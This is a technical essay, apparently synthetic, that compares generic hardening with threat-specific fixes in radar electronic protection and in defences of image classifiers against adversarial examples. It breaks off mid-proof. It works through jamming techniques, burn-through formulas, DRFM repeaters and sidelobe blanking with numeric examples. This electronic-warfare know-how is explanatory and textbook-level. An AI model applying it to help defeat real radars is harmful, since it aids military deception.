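# Generic hardening and threat-specific fixes in radar and machine learning

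## Two ways to defend a radar or a learned model

Radar jamming means transmitting or reflecting radio energy to blind or deceive a radar. Military engineers call it electronic countermeasures (ECM). Electronic protection is any feature or tactic that keeps a radar working despite jamming. Older books call it electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM). Both jamming and protection against it date back to the Second World War.

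Machine learning has a similar but more recent contest between attackers and defenders. A small, well-chosen change to a photograph can make a program that labels photographs give an answer no person would give. This was shown in 2013 to work against neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition, and researchers have been proposing and breaking defences since.

In both radar and machine learning, a designer can use generic hardening or threat-specific fixes. Generic hardening relies on a limit to the attacker's resources or position, so the designer does not need to know which technique the attacker will use. A threat-specific fix exploits a known feature of one technique. For example, a radar antenna that receives very little from the side is generic hardening, because it weakens the signal from every jammer off to the side. A circuit that ignores the late part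 of each echo is a threat-specific fix, because it defeats false echoes that arrive slightly after the true one but does little against other attacks.

### Echoes, lobes and jammers

A pulsed radar sends a short burst of radio energy and then switches to receiving. An object in the beam scatters some of the energy back. The delay τ between pulse and echo gives the range, R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, so each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres of range. The direction in which the antenna points gives the object's direction. Every receiver also contains random noise, so the radar registers a target only when the received power exceeds a threshold.

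An antenna sends and receives most strongly in one direction, called its main lobe, and more weakly in others, called its sidelobes. The main lobe is usually more than 30 decibels (dB) stronger than the sidelobes. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 30 dB is a factor of a thousand. A jammer in a sidelobe therefore usually has to be more than a thousand times as powerful as one in the main lobe to put the same energy into the receiver.

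Noise jamming, one of two broad ways to jam a radar, hides the echo in noise. Masters (1981), in *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation*, a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, notes that the attacker needs to know only the radar's location and frequency, and sometimes only roughly. The main requirement is power. A spot jammer concentrates its noise in a band one or two percent of the centre frequency wide and wastes little power, but its operator must know where to tune it. A barrage jammer spreads its noise over ten percent or more, so most of the power falls outside the receiver's band. For example, if a 500-watt jammer covers 200 MHz and the radar's receiver is 3 MHz wide, only 7.5 watts fall within the receiver's band. Strong noise can even hide an echo that arrives at a different time, because the receiver automatically reduces its amplification in response to the noise.

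Deception jamming sends false echoes. The jammer picks up the radar's pulse, delays it or shifts its frequency, and sends it back, so that the radar shows targets that do not exist or follows a false echo away from the real aircraft. This takes much less power than noise jamming, because the jammer transmits only in short pulses, as the radar does, while a noise jammer must transmit continuously. The radar's operators may also fail to notice deception jamming, whereas they usually notice noise jamming and can respond. But the attacker needs information about the radar, because a false echo has to match the true one in frequency, pulse length, repetition rate and scan pattern. If the radar varies these unpredictably, the attacker may be unable to keep up.

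Attackers face a choice similar to the defender's. Masters describes how jamming began with noise, moved to deception as its practitioners grew more skilled, and then shifted back towards noise as radars got better at rejecting false echoes. Noise came back because most changes to a radar don't affect how well noise jamming works.

### How much jamming is enough

The quantity that decides most of these contests is the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S: jamming power divided by echo power at the radar receiver. Take first a jammer carried by the target itself. Let the radar transmit power $P_t$ through an antenna of gain $G_t$, the factor by which the antenna concentrates power in its main lobe, and receive with gain $G_r$. The target has a radar cross-section σ, the area that describes how strongly it reflects. At wavelength λ the echo power is

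$$S = \frac{P_t G_t G_r \lambda^2 \sigma}{(4\pi)^3 R^4}.$$

The fourth power of range appears because the energy spreads out twice, once on the way to the target and once on the way back. The jammer's signal makes only the return trip. With jammer power $P_j$ and jammer antenna gain $G_j$,

$$J = \frac{P_j G_j G_r \lambda^2}{(4\pi)^2 R^2}, \qquad \frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi P_j G_j R^2}{P_t G_t \sigma}.$$

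J/S grows as the square of the range. At long range the jammer has an enormous advantage, and it loses that advantage as the target flies closer. Let $(J/S)_{min}$ be the smallest ratio at which the jamming still works. Setting J/S equal to it and solving for R gives the burn-through range, inside which the radar detects the target in spite of the jamming:

$$R_{BT} = \sqrt{\frac{P_t G_t \sigma \,(J/S)_{min}}{4\pi P_j G_j}}.$$

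For example, suppose a radar transmits 100 kilowatts with an antenna gain of 42 dB, and an aircraft with a cross-section of 18 square metres carries a 100-watt jammer with a gain of 6 dB. The echo and the jamming are equally strong at 2.4 km. If the jamming must be four times as strong as the echo (6 dB) to hide the aircraft, burn-through occurs at about 4.8 km. At 30 km the jamming is over 150 times as strong as the echo, although the radar transmits a thousand times as much power as the jammer.

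A distant jammer, which stays far back and covers other aircraft, changes the geometry. Its own range from the radar, $R_J$, is now separate from the target's range, $R_T$, and its signal usually enters through a sidelobe of gain $G_{SL}$ while the echo enters through the main lobe of gain $G_{ML}$. If the noise covers a bandwidth $B_J$ at least as wide as the receiver's bandwidth $B_R$, then

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{4\pi P_j G_j G_{SL} R_T^4}{P_t G_t G_{ML}\, \sigma R_J^2}\cdot\frac{B_R}{B_J}.$$

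Now J/S grows as the fourth power of the target's range, and the burn-through range is

$$R_{BT} = \left[\frac{(J/S)_{min}\, P_t G_t G_{ML}\, \sigma R_J^2}{4\pi P_j G_j G_{SL}}\cdot\frac{B_J}{B_R}\right]^{1/4}.$$

If the 500-watt barrage jammer is 200 km from the same radar, has an antenna gain of 20 dB, and lines up with the main lobe, the radar detects the 18-square-metre aircraft only inside 26 km. If the jamming enters through sidelobes 30 dB weaker, the burn-through range increases to about 148 km. Both figures ignore losses and receiver noise. The designer doesn't need to know the jammer's waveform to get this improvement, which depends entirely on where the jammer is.

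Because of the fourth root, raising the radar's power also adds little range. Doubling it increases the burn-through range by 19 percent against a distant jammer and by 41 percent against a jammer on the target.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For a photograph, the input is a long list x of pixel brightness values. The model computes a score $z_k(x)$ for every class k and outputs the class with the highest score, $f(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x)$. Instead of writing the scoring rule by hand, the designer runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, to reduce its loss, a measure of error on correctly labeled examples. The trained model can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, but the designer has no simple description of where one class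 ends and the next begins.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) surveys the ways of making one in its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. An attacker who knows the whole model can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeat. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers has a harder job, but recent methods typically succeed with fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also build the example against a substitute model and then use it on the real one, which often works. Attackers can alter physical objects as well as digital files. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier fail by putting black and white stickers on the sign.

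A perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the changes an attacker may make. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Researchers state a threat model, which is the set of changes they assume the attacker can make. In the most common threat model, the attacker may add any perturbation δ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, and the model f is robust at an input x with true class y if $f(x+\delta) = y$ for every such δ. The bars denote a measure of the perturbation's size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $\ell_0$ is the number of changed pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets each pixel's brightness change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

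The budget ε is a little like jamming power, since both limit the strength of an attack, but a jammer's generator, amplifier and antenna limit its power, while researchers choose ε. Real attackers need not stay within it. NIST cites a study in which a commercial detector of phishing webpages sent 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything under a budget.

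### Two strategies in the engineering literature

Radar handbooks tend to sort protective techniques by hardware. Farina's *Electronic Counter-Countermeasures*, a chapter of the *Radar Handbook*, groups them by antenna, transmitter, receiver and signal processing. Each group includes some techniques that rely on a limit on what the attacker can do and others that rely on a feature of one attack.

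The same division appears in engineers' advice to designers. Because techniques change so quickly, Masters asks the designer to build in "maximum resistance to interfering signals in general", to respond fast to new kinds of jamming, and to anticipate future ones where possible. General resistance is hardening, and Masters thinks much of it follows from good engineering, because jamming often resembles natural noise and a radar designed for a high signal-to-noise ratio therefore resists jamming as well. Fast response relies on fixes. It requires intelligence about what the other side is doing, and it favours protection that crews can change in the field, an advantage Masters calls often decisive. Anticipation can involve either approach, since a designer who expects a particular trick may prepare a fix for it or look for something that makes the whole class of tricks harder.

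Either strategy may serve the same goal. For example, rejecting false echoes is one of the seven objectives of electronic protection that Masters lists. A radar can do this by adding a code to its own pulses, which forces an attacker to reproduce the code in any later deception. It can also look for a peculiarity in the false signal, which works until attackers remove that peculiarity.

In *Bistatic Radar*, a textbook on radars whose transmitter and receiver are at separate sites, Willis writes that the designer should make jamming prohibitively expensive or, failing that, make every type of jamming equally expensive, so that the radar is not vulnerable to any particular type. An attacker who can choose among techniques will use the cheapest that works. If $C(a, D)$ is what technique $a$ costs the attacker against design $D$, the attacker pays $\min_a C(a, D)$, and the designer should look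 for the $D$ that maximizes this minimum. Further protection against an already expensive technique is wasted while a cheap one remains. Where effort can be moved between defenses, shifting it from the strong ones to the weakest helps until the costs are equal.

To apply this a designer needs a way to say how much a given feature adds. S. L. Johnston proposed one in 1974, the ECCM improvement factor. As ElAyadi and Ibrahim (1999), in *A Global Approach to Objective Evaluation and Comparison of Potential Performances*, restate it, the factor is the jamming power needed to produce some effect on the radar with the feature, divided by the power needed for the same effect without it, in decibels:

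$$\text{EIF} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{J_{\text{with}}}{J_{\text{without}}}.$$

A factor of 20 dB means the attacker needs a hundred times the power. Each factor applies only to a particular kind of jamming, so a feature with a high factor against one jammer may not help against another.

The table below uses invented numbers to show why that matters. Each entry is the power, in watts, that a jammer on the target needs to succeed at a fixed range. Each fix has an improvement factor of 20 dB against one jammer, and increasing the transmitted power has an improvement factor of 10 dB against all three.

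| Illustration only: watts needed | Noise | False range | False direction | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added feature | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Fix for false ranges | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Fix for false directions | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Ten times the transmitted power | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Each fix raises the power needed for one type of attack a hundredfold. False ranges originally took the least power, but once they are fixed, the attacker can switch to false directions with only twice the original power. The fix for false directions doesn't raise the minimum power an attacker needs, because false ranges still take less. The stronger transmitter has the lowest improvement factor of the three defences, but it raises that minimum tenfold.

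But a designer can install both fixes. The attack that needs the least power is then noise at 100 watts, the same as with the stronger transmitter. Two circuits may also cost far less than a transmitter ten times as powerful. The two defenses differ once somebody invents a fourth technique. If it needs 15 watts against the original radar, it still needs 15 against a radar with both fixes, but 150 against the one with the stronger transmitter, provided that it too must overpower the echo. Hardening also has a weakness. Masters remarks that the gain from raising transmitter power disappears if the jammer's power rises as well.

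ElAyadi and Ibrahim object more basically that the improvement factor can rate a device or a string of devices, but not a whole radar. Transmitted power and antenna gain matter a great deal under jamming, yet engineers do not usually count them as electronic protection. Johnston's factor suited early radars, where protection came as separate fixes. It is less straightforward to calculate for later designs, because much of their protection lies in features spread through the radar.

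Their formulas also show that one design choice can improve one entry and worsen another. If a radar of fixed average power transmits for a larger share of the time, its peak power falls, so an enemy receiver has more trouble detecting it. But the radar also becomes easier to deceive with a repeater, a jammer that sends back copies of the radar's pulses.

Two families of defence in machine learning seem to fit this scheme. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's output on a given input. Adversarial training generates attacks against a model during training and teaches it the correct labels for them. NIST counts adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification among the most promising defences. The last two are ways to obtain a proof of robustness. Randomized smoothing takes the model's most likely answer under added random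 noise, while formal verification checks the model itself mathematically. Adversarial training and smoothing reduce accuracy, and formal verification requires a great deal of computation.

In the proposed parallel, certified robustness corresponds to generic hardening because a proof covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and adversarial training corresponds to patching because the model learns from particular attacks. The parallel would hold if a certificate raised the lowest table entry among attacks available to a real adversary, and if adversarial training raised only the entries for attacks like those used in training.

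## Frequency agility and spread spectrum

A noise jammer works best when it concentrates all its power in the receiver's band, so its operator must know the radar's frequency. Frequency agility denies the operator this knowledge by repeatedly changing the radar's carrier frequency, the frequency of the radio wave inside the pulse. Agility is one of the spread spectrum techniques, in which a signal occupies far more bandwidth than it needs. Masters lists four ways for a radar to use more than one frequency: it can transmit on several at once, change between groups of pulses, change on every pulse, or change during the pulse. The more often the frequency changes, the less time a jammer has to react.

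### How hopping dilutes noise

A radar with a 5 MHz wide receiver that can tune anywhere in a 500 MHz band has 100 separate channels. Before each pulse, the radar picks a channel at random and tunes its transmitter and receiver to it. A spot jammer still on the previous channel has a 1 in 100 chance of being on the new one.

The jammer can respond by covering the whole band. Only 5 MHz of its 500 MHz of noise then enters the receiver, so J/S falls by a factor of 100, or 20 dB. Burn-through range varies as the square root of that factor when the jammer is on the target, and as the fourth root when the jammer is distant. It therefore grows by

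$$\sqrt{100} = 10 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 100^{1/4} \approx 3.2.$$

The aircraft in the earlier example carried a 100-watt jammer that hid it until it came within 4.8 km of the radar. If the jammer has to cover all 100 channels, the radar burns through at 48 km. The 500-watt jammer 200 km away, lined up with the main lobe, would hold burn-through to about 9 km if it could concentrate its noise in the receiver's band. If it has to cover 100 times that bandwidth, the radar burns through at about 29 km. In both cases, frequency agility has an ECCM improvement factor of 20 dB, which applies to any noise jammer that cannot follow the hops.

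The jammer can also cover only part of the band. If it fills 50 MHz, a tenth of the band, its noise there is ten times as dense as it would be across the whole band, but only one pulse in ten falls in that part. A radar that compares several pulses still gets nine out of ten free of jamming.

A sweep jammer sweeps a narrow band of noise back and forth across the whole frequency range. This became easy in the 1950s with the carcinotron, a microwave tube whose frequency is controlled by voltage, and some people feared that it would make ground radar useless. The noise hits each channel at full strength, but only for a moment. But if it returns quickly enough, the receiver never settles, because its tuned circuits keep oscillating after each burst. USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989) describes this effect, but still counts pushing jammers out of spot jamming and into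 the less efficient sweep and barrage modes as a main benefit of frequency agility.

The same manual describes radars that listen for jamming, then move to the least jammed frequency, though it notes that this frequency may not stay clear for long. This rule also makes the radar easier to predict, since an attacker could draw it to a chosen frequency by leaving a gap in the noise there.

### Jammers that follow

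A follower jammer measures the frequency of each pulse as it arrives and retunes to match. Suppose the jammer is on board the target and takes a time $t_r$ to react. The echo leaves the target when the pulse arrives, and the jamming leaves $t_r$ later. Both travel the same path back to the radar, so if the pulse lasts $T$, the noise overlaps only the last $T - t_r$ of the echo. A jammer that takes 10 microseconds to react misses a 1-microsecond echo completely. Its noise can still hide other aircraft more than 1.5 km behind it, until the radar sends the next pulse on another channel.

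A distant follower jammer has a worse problem. The radar's pulse must reach the jammer and the noise must travel back, which takes at least $2R_J/c + t_r$, while the echo from an aircraft at range $R_T$ returns after $2R_T/c$. With the jammer at 200 km and the aircraft at 50 km, the echo returns after 333 microseconds and the noise after at least 1,333. By then the radar may already be receiving on another channel. A follower cannot cover an aircraft that is much closer to the radar than the jammer is, however fast its electronics, unless it can predict the frequency. This is a clear example of generic hardening because the limit comes from the attacker's position and the speed of light.

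When the jammer is on the target, the outcome depends on how fast each side can retune, and jammers have become much faster. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* that a modern jammer needs tens of nanoseconds to detect a carrier frequency. If a jammer takes 50 nanoseconds in total to respond, its noise covers 95 percent of a 1-microsecond echo, so changing frequency between pulses gives that echo almost no protection.

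### Coded pulses and processing gain

A long pulse carries more energy than a short one of the same power, which helps the echo to compete with noise. But the echoes of two aircraft flying close together then overlap, and the radar sees one target. Pulse compression gets around this by marking the pulse. The transmitter varies the frequency or phase during the pulse in a known pattern, often a chirp, which is a steady sweep in frequency. The receiver then searches for the pattern by correlation: it slides a stored copy $s$ of the pulse along the received signal $r$, multiplies the two, and adds up the products:

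$$y(\tau) = \int r(t)\, s^*(t-\tau)\, dt.$$

For example, suppose the pulse consists of seven pieces with the signs + + + − − + −, where a minus means a reversed phase. When the copy lines up with the echo, every product is +1 and the sum is 7. At any other alignment, the sum is 0 or −1. Noise is unrelated to the code, so its products are positive about as often as negative, and the sum of seven typically has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{7}$. The echo's power therefore grows by a factor of 49 and the noise's by a factor of 7, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 7.

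A pulse of duration T and bandwidth B contains about BT independent pieces, and the processing gain is

$$G_p = BT, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10\log_{10}(BT) \text{ in decibels}.$$

A 1-microsecond chirp that sweeps through 100 MHz has a gain of 100, or 20 dB. It can also separate targets 1.5 metres apart in range, while a plain pulse of the same length can only separate targets 150 metres apart. A jammer that sends back a plain pulse of the right length gets none of this gain, because the receiver matches the frequency sweep, not the pulse length.

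Processing gain helps against a jammer because a coded pulse occupies more bandwidth than a plain one. Against natural noise, which fills every frequency evenly, a coded pulse is no easier to detect than a plain pulse with the same energy. A plain 1-microsecond pulse occupies about 1 MHz, and a spot jammer can concentrate its power there. The chirp occupies 100 MHz, and the jammer has to fill all of it. Hopping also forces the jammer to spread its power, by moving a narrow signal around, and the two effects multiply. If a radar hops a 20-microsecond, 5 MHz coded pulse over 500 MHz, noise spread across the whole band loses 20 dB to the hopping and 20 dB to the correlation, a factor of 10,000 altogether.

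These calculations do not depend on the jammer's waveform. Noise, random pulses and signals not yet invented are all weakened by about the same factor on average, provided they are unrelated to the code. The jammer's total power does matter, and an attacker who transmits 100 times as much regains 20 dB. Secrecy also matters. Britain's Type 85, a Cold War early warning radar, could combine the outputs of twelve klystrons (high-power microwave tubes) into sixty frequencies. Its operators used only four of the klystrons in peacetime so that Soviet listeners would not learn what the radar would transmit in a war.

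If a radar chooses among L channels uniformly at random, a jammer that must pick a channel before the pulse arrives will be right once in L times on average, however it guesses. This limit does not apply to a jammer that can wait for the pulse and detect which channel it is on.

### Repeaters and digital memory

A repeater sends back a copy of the radar's own pulse, so it doesn't need to work out the frequency or code. Modern repeaters use digital radio frequency memory (DRFM), which shifts the incoming signal down to a frequency it can sample, stores the samples, and plays them back after a chosen delay, optionally with altered strength or frequency. The copy matches the radar's code, so correlation raises it by the same 20 dB as the true echo.

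A repeater also upsets the arithmetic of burn-through. The noise jammer in the earlier formulas had a fixed output, while the output of a simple repeater rises and falls with the radar signal that reaches it. Masters works through the consequence. If $G_e$ is the repeater's electronic gain and $G_j$ the gain of its antenna, then for a repeater on the target

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{G_e\, G_j^2\, \lambda^2}{4\pi\sigma}.$$

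The range, the radar's power and its antenna gain have all cancelled out. At 10 GHz, for the 18-square-metre aircraft with a 6 dB jamming antenna, an electronic gain of 42 dB makes the false echo as strong as the true one at every range, until the amplifier reaches its limit. At 30 km from the 100-kilowatt radar, the repeater needs to transmit only about 0.6 watts. A noise jammer would need about 63 watts within the receiver's band to match a coded echo with 20 dB of processing gain. Raising the radar's power helped against all three jammers in the earlier illustration, but it does not help against the repeater until the repeater's amplifier reaches its limit.

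A repeater cannot return a pulse before receiving it. If it records the whole pulse first, its copy trails the true echo by at least the pulse's duration. That puts the false target at least 150 metres behind the real one for a 1-microsecond pulse, and at least 15 km behind for a 100-microsecond pulse. The repeater would normally have to transmit before the pulse arrives to place a false target in front of the real one, but it cannot predict the pulse's frequency when the radar hops randomly.

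A jammer can exploit the fact that a chirp ties frequency to time. If it shifts the frequency of its copy, the false target appears at a different range after compression. For the 1-microsecond, 100 MHz chirp, a 10 MHz shift moves the false target by 15 metres, forwards or backwards depending on the shift's direction.

### Interrupted sampling and two answers to it

In interrupted-sampling repeater jamming, the jammer records a short slice of the pulse, sends it back while the rest of the pulse is still arriving, then records another slice. The false echo therefore needs to trail the true one by only about the length of a slice. *AWSPNet* (2025) describes a version in which a detector triggers on the rising edge of the pulse and the jammer keeps forwarding slices until it detects the falling edge. A jammer that returns half the pulse loses 6 dB compared with one that returns all of it, which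 is much less than the 20 dB that noise loses.

The chopping creates extra false targets too. Switching a signal on and off $f_s$ times a second produces copies of its spectrum, shifted by multiples of $f_s$:

$$G(f) = \sum_n a_n\, S(f - n f_s),$$

where S is the spectrum of the radar's pulse and $a_n$ sets the strength of each copy. With a chirp, the receiver turns each frequency shift into a shift in range, so a single jammer produces a row of false targets. *End-to-End Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming Countermeasure Network Under Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* points out that changing the waveform between pulses is no help, because the jammer does all its work within one pulse.

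*Interrupted-Sampling Repeater Jamming Suppression for Frequency-Agile Radar Based on Time–Frequency Analysis* sorts the many responses researchers have tried into waveform design, reconstruction and subtraction of the jamming, separation of mixed signals, filtering of a transformed signal, and learned methods. Li and Li (2025), in *Anti-interrupted sampling repeater jamming via linear canonical Wigner distribution lightweight LFM detection*, object that waveform design and reconstruction need accurate estimates of the jammer's settings, which a DRFM can easily change.

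Li and Li's method uses the gaps in the jamming to tell it apart from the true echo. It turns the received signal into an image with time along one axis and frequency along the other. In this image, the true echo of a chirp is one long unbroken line, while the jamming is a broken one. A small neural network, which Li and Li adapted to favour long lines over short segments, finds the echo. The method then keeps only a narrow strip around the echo's line, converts the result back into a signal and compresses it as usual.

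Li and Li simulated a 1-microsecond, 100 MHz chirp and an aircraft 900 metres away. The main false target was 27 metres behind the aircraft and just as strong, and the echo was 12 dB weaker than the background noise. The method improved the ratio of the true echo to the strongest false one by about 13 dB and weakened the true echo by about 1 dB. It detected the target 90 percent of the time with echoes 4.5 dB and 3.6 dB weaker, relative to the noise, than two older filters needed. The older filters use energy to separate jamming from echoes, and one of them removed the aircraft's echo because the jammer had matched its strength.

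That failure shows how such fixes stop working once attackers adapt. The older filters relied on jamming being louder than the echo, so jammers could beat them by turning the power down. The new method is also threat-specific because it relies on gaps in the jamming. An attacker who learns this could record the whole pulse and return it intact, which would produce its own unbroken line. Doing so would mean a longer delay, so the fix would still prevent the attacker from placing false targets close behind the aircraft.

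Threat-specific fixes can damage the signal they protect. A common fix sets the high-energy jammed samples to zero. According to *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (2025), this leaves regularly spaced gaps in the echo's spectrum, which produce false peaks at regular intervals in the range profile, the radar's record of how strongly each part of the target reflects. The peaks make the type of aircraft harder to recognise.

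Liu and colleagues try to avoid jamming by changing frequency within each pulse. Their simulated radar divides a pulse into four subpulses of 3 microseconds and chooses one of three frequencies for each, which gives 81 possible patterns. The radar learns from experience which patterns to use. In one example, it sends subpulses at 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz above the centre frequency while the jammer sends noise at 6, 6, 14 and 14, so two of the four subpulses get through.

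They compare four learning methods. Exp3, a standard method, adjusts its choices using only the result of the pattern it just tried. A deep Q-network trains a neural network to predict how well each choice will turn out. The first of their own methods, action modelling, works out which frequencies the jammer used, calculates how all 81 patterns would have fared against them, and shifts probability towards the better ones. Their second, opponent modelling, also counts how the jammer has behaved after each recent sequence of pulses and prepares a separate reply for each sequence. The table gives the number of pulses each method needed to keep the echo 3 dB above the combined jamming and noise, averaged over 1,000 trials.

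| Learning method | Jammer with fixed habits | Jammer that copies set positions from the last two pulses | Jammer that favours the commonest recent frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 9,000 | not reached | not reached |
| Deep Q-network | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Action modelling | 1,500 | not reached | not reached |
| Opponent modelling | 8 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second, 2,200 pulses take about two seconds and 1.2 million take twenty minutes, by which time an air battle may be over.

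Action modelling has the more generic mathematical guarantee, which holds for any sequence of choices the jammer makes. Over N pulses, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{N}$, so the average shortfall per pulse shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is weak, however, because every fixed strategy may do badly against a jammer that adapts. Opponent modelling has a stronger guarantee, which compares it with the best reply to each pulse, but the proof assumes that the jammer follows a fixed rule based on recent pulses. The bound also grows with the number of possible histories. Even if a history includes only the radar's own last two pulses, there are 6,561 possibilities, and the bound places no useful limit on the loss until about 115,000 pulses have passed. The quick results in the table are due to the simplicity of the simulated jammers,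 not the theorem.

Hopping between frequencies within the pulse is a generic defense, while the method that learns fastest is partly tied to one kind of jammer. The simulated jammers are also easier to counter than the threat Liu and colleagues describe. The simulated ones choose their frequencies from the previous two pulses, whereas a jammer that reads a frequency in tens of nanoseconds could follow each 3-microsecond subpulse as it arrives. Learning can also make the radar predictable. The jammer with fixed behavior never used the 22 MHz channel, so the radar's best response was to send everything there, where a more responsive jammer would soon find it.

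### The price of agility

Agility interferes with Doppler processing, which is how a radar picks out a moving aircraft from the much stronger echoes of hills and buildings. Between one pulse and the next a moving target changes its distance slightly, and this changes the phase of its echo. For pulse number n, sent at frequency $f_n$ with an interval $T_r$ between pulses, the phase is

$$\phi_n = -\frac{4\pi f_n}{c}\,(r + v\,n\,T_r),$$

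where r is the target's initial range and v its speed away from the radar. If the frequency stays the same, the part that depends on r is constant, so any change in phase reveals motion. If the frequency hops, that part changes as well, and a stationary hill no longer gives a steady phase. After a hop of 1 MHz the phase turns through a full circle for every 150 metres of range. After a hop of 500 MHz it does so every 30 centimetres, and the radar seldom knows the range that well in advance.

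*Analysis of Frequency Agile Radar via Compressed Sensing* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a problem of missing data. A radar that transmitted on all M channels with each of N pulses would get MN measurements, enough to fill a grid of M fine range steps and N speeds. A hopping radar gets only N measurements for the same grid. Ordinary correlation still works well for a single reflecting point. When there are several, each spreads a low pedestal of false response across the grid, and a strong target's pedestal can hide a weak target.

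Compressed sensing can get around this problem if most of the grid is empty, because the radar can look for the smallest set of reflecting points that fits the measurements. Huang and colleagues prove that, with random hopping, an exhaustive search can recover up to about N/2 points, but that search is impractically slow. For a faster method, the guaranteed number is only of the order of $\sqrt{N/\log(NM)}$. With N = 512 pulses and M = 32 channels, the two limits are 256 and, ignoring constant factors, about 7. They also built a prototype with those settings, hopping over 1 GHz, and recovered the range profile and speed of a moving car. A single car is a fairly easy test, though. The guarantees depend on a nearly empty scene, so they don't cover a radar looking down at broken ground.

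Sending several frequencies in each pulse provides more measurements. *Multi-Carrier Agile Phased Array Radar* (2019) proposes two such designs. One transmits a random selection of carriers at the same time. The other, CAESAR, combines random frequencies with variation across the antenna, so it does not need very wideband signals.

Pulse compression uses long pulses, which limit detection at short range. A radar that transmits and receives through one antenna usually cannot do both at once, so with a 100-microsecond pulse it cannot detect anything within 15 km.

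The simplest way to keep Doppler processing is to hold one frequency for a group of pulses and hop between groups. If each group has 16 pulses, a follower jammer can measure the frequency of the first and jam the other 15. Because it has the frequency before those 15 are sent, even a distant jammer can transmit in time to hide aircraft closer to the radar than itself.

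## Sidelobe blanking, sidelobe cancellation and home-on-jam

Frequency hopping and coded pulses force a jammer to spread its power over a wide band. A radar can also exploit the direction the jamming comes from. It can discard or subtract what comes in through the sidelobes, and its missiles can steer towards the source.

### Maisel's second channel

A receiver connected to a single antenna cannot determine which lobe a signal came through. A strong pulse in a sidelobe can produce the same output as a weak echo in the main lobe, so a jammer to the north can create false targets to the east when the antenna points that way.

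Maisel (1968), in *Performance of Sidelobe Blanking Systems*, analysed a circuit that removes such false targets, and engineers now call it the Maisel blanker. It adds an auxiliary channel with its own omnidirectional antenna, which receives about equally well from every direction. This antenna is slightly more sensitive than the main antenna's sidelobes and far less sensitive than its main lobe. A signal from the side is therefore stronger in the auxiliary channel, and a signal from the front is stronger in the main channel. If u is the power in the main channel and v the power in the auxiliary channel, the blanker discards the main channel's output whenever

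$$\frac{v}{u} > F,$$

where F is a threshold that the designer chooses. (Masters describes the same circuit under the name of sidelobe cancellation, which most engineers now use for the subtraction method described below.)

Coşkun and Candan (2016), in *Design of Maisel sidelobe blankers with a guarantee on the gap to optimality*, set out the conditions on the two antennas. Let the main lobe have a gain of 1, the sidelobes a gain of δ², and the auxiliary antenna a gain of ω². A jammer of power α in the sidelobes produces δ²α in the main channel and ω²α in the auxiliary channel, so v/u is ω²/δ². This ratio is the gain margin, β². A target in the main lobe gives v/u = ω². To blank the jammer and keep the target, the designer needs

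$$\beta^2 \ge 1, \qquad \beta^2 \ge F, \qquad \omega^2 \le F.$$

For example, if the auxiliary antenna's gain is 30 dB below the main lobe's and the sidelobes are 35 dB below it, the jammer gives a ratio of 3.2 and the target a ratio of 0.001. Without noise, any threshold between the two would separate them perfectly. The jammer's power cancels out of the ratio and its waveform does not affect it, so the blanker is generic hardening that relies only on the jammer being outside the main lobe.

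Receiver noise makes the choice of F harder. A weak echo is sometimes no stronger than the noise in the auxiliary channel, and the blanker then discards a real target. Suppose the echo's strength varies randomly from one scan of the antenna to the next, as it does in a standard model called Swerling 1. If ω² is very small, the probability of wrongly blanking a target is about

$$P_{tb} \approx \frac{1}{1 + F\,(1 + \text{SNR})},$$

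where SNR is the average ratio of echo to noise. With F at 0.001, the blanker would discard 99 percent of targets whose echoes average 9 dB above the noise. To lose only 5 percent of them, the designer has to raise F to about 2.1, which is uncomfortably close to the jammer's ratio of 3.2.

A larger gain margin would help, but an amplifier cannot provide one because it would also amplify the auxiliary channel's noise. The designer mostly has to lower the main antenna's sidelobes, and reflections at the site can offset some of that reduction. Jacobus and Bark (1977), in *Automatic Jammer Location Techniques*, a survey for the US Air Force, note that hills, buildings and power lines reflect signals into the main lobe, so the effective sidelobes of a ground radar are seldom much more than 25 dB below the main lobe's peak.

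### The price of not knowing the jammer's strength

Maisel's ratio test is a simple rule that nobody derived from a theory of the best possible test. Coşkun and Candan measured how much it loses. Their standard of comparison is the Neyman–Pearson test, which blanks the most jammers of any test that wrongly blanks no more than a given share of targets. For received signals x, it computes a likelihood ratio and blanks when

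$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{jammer})}{p(x \mid \text{target})} > \zeta.$$

The proof that no test does better is short. Let φ(x) be 1 where this test blanks and 0 where it does not, and let φ*(x) do the same for any rival test. Wherever the two disagree, the choice of φ guarantees that

$$\big[\varphi(x) - \varphi^*(x)\big]\,\big[p(x \mid \text{jammer}) - \zeta\, p(x \mid \text{target})\big] \ge 0.$$

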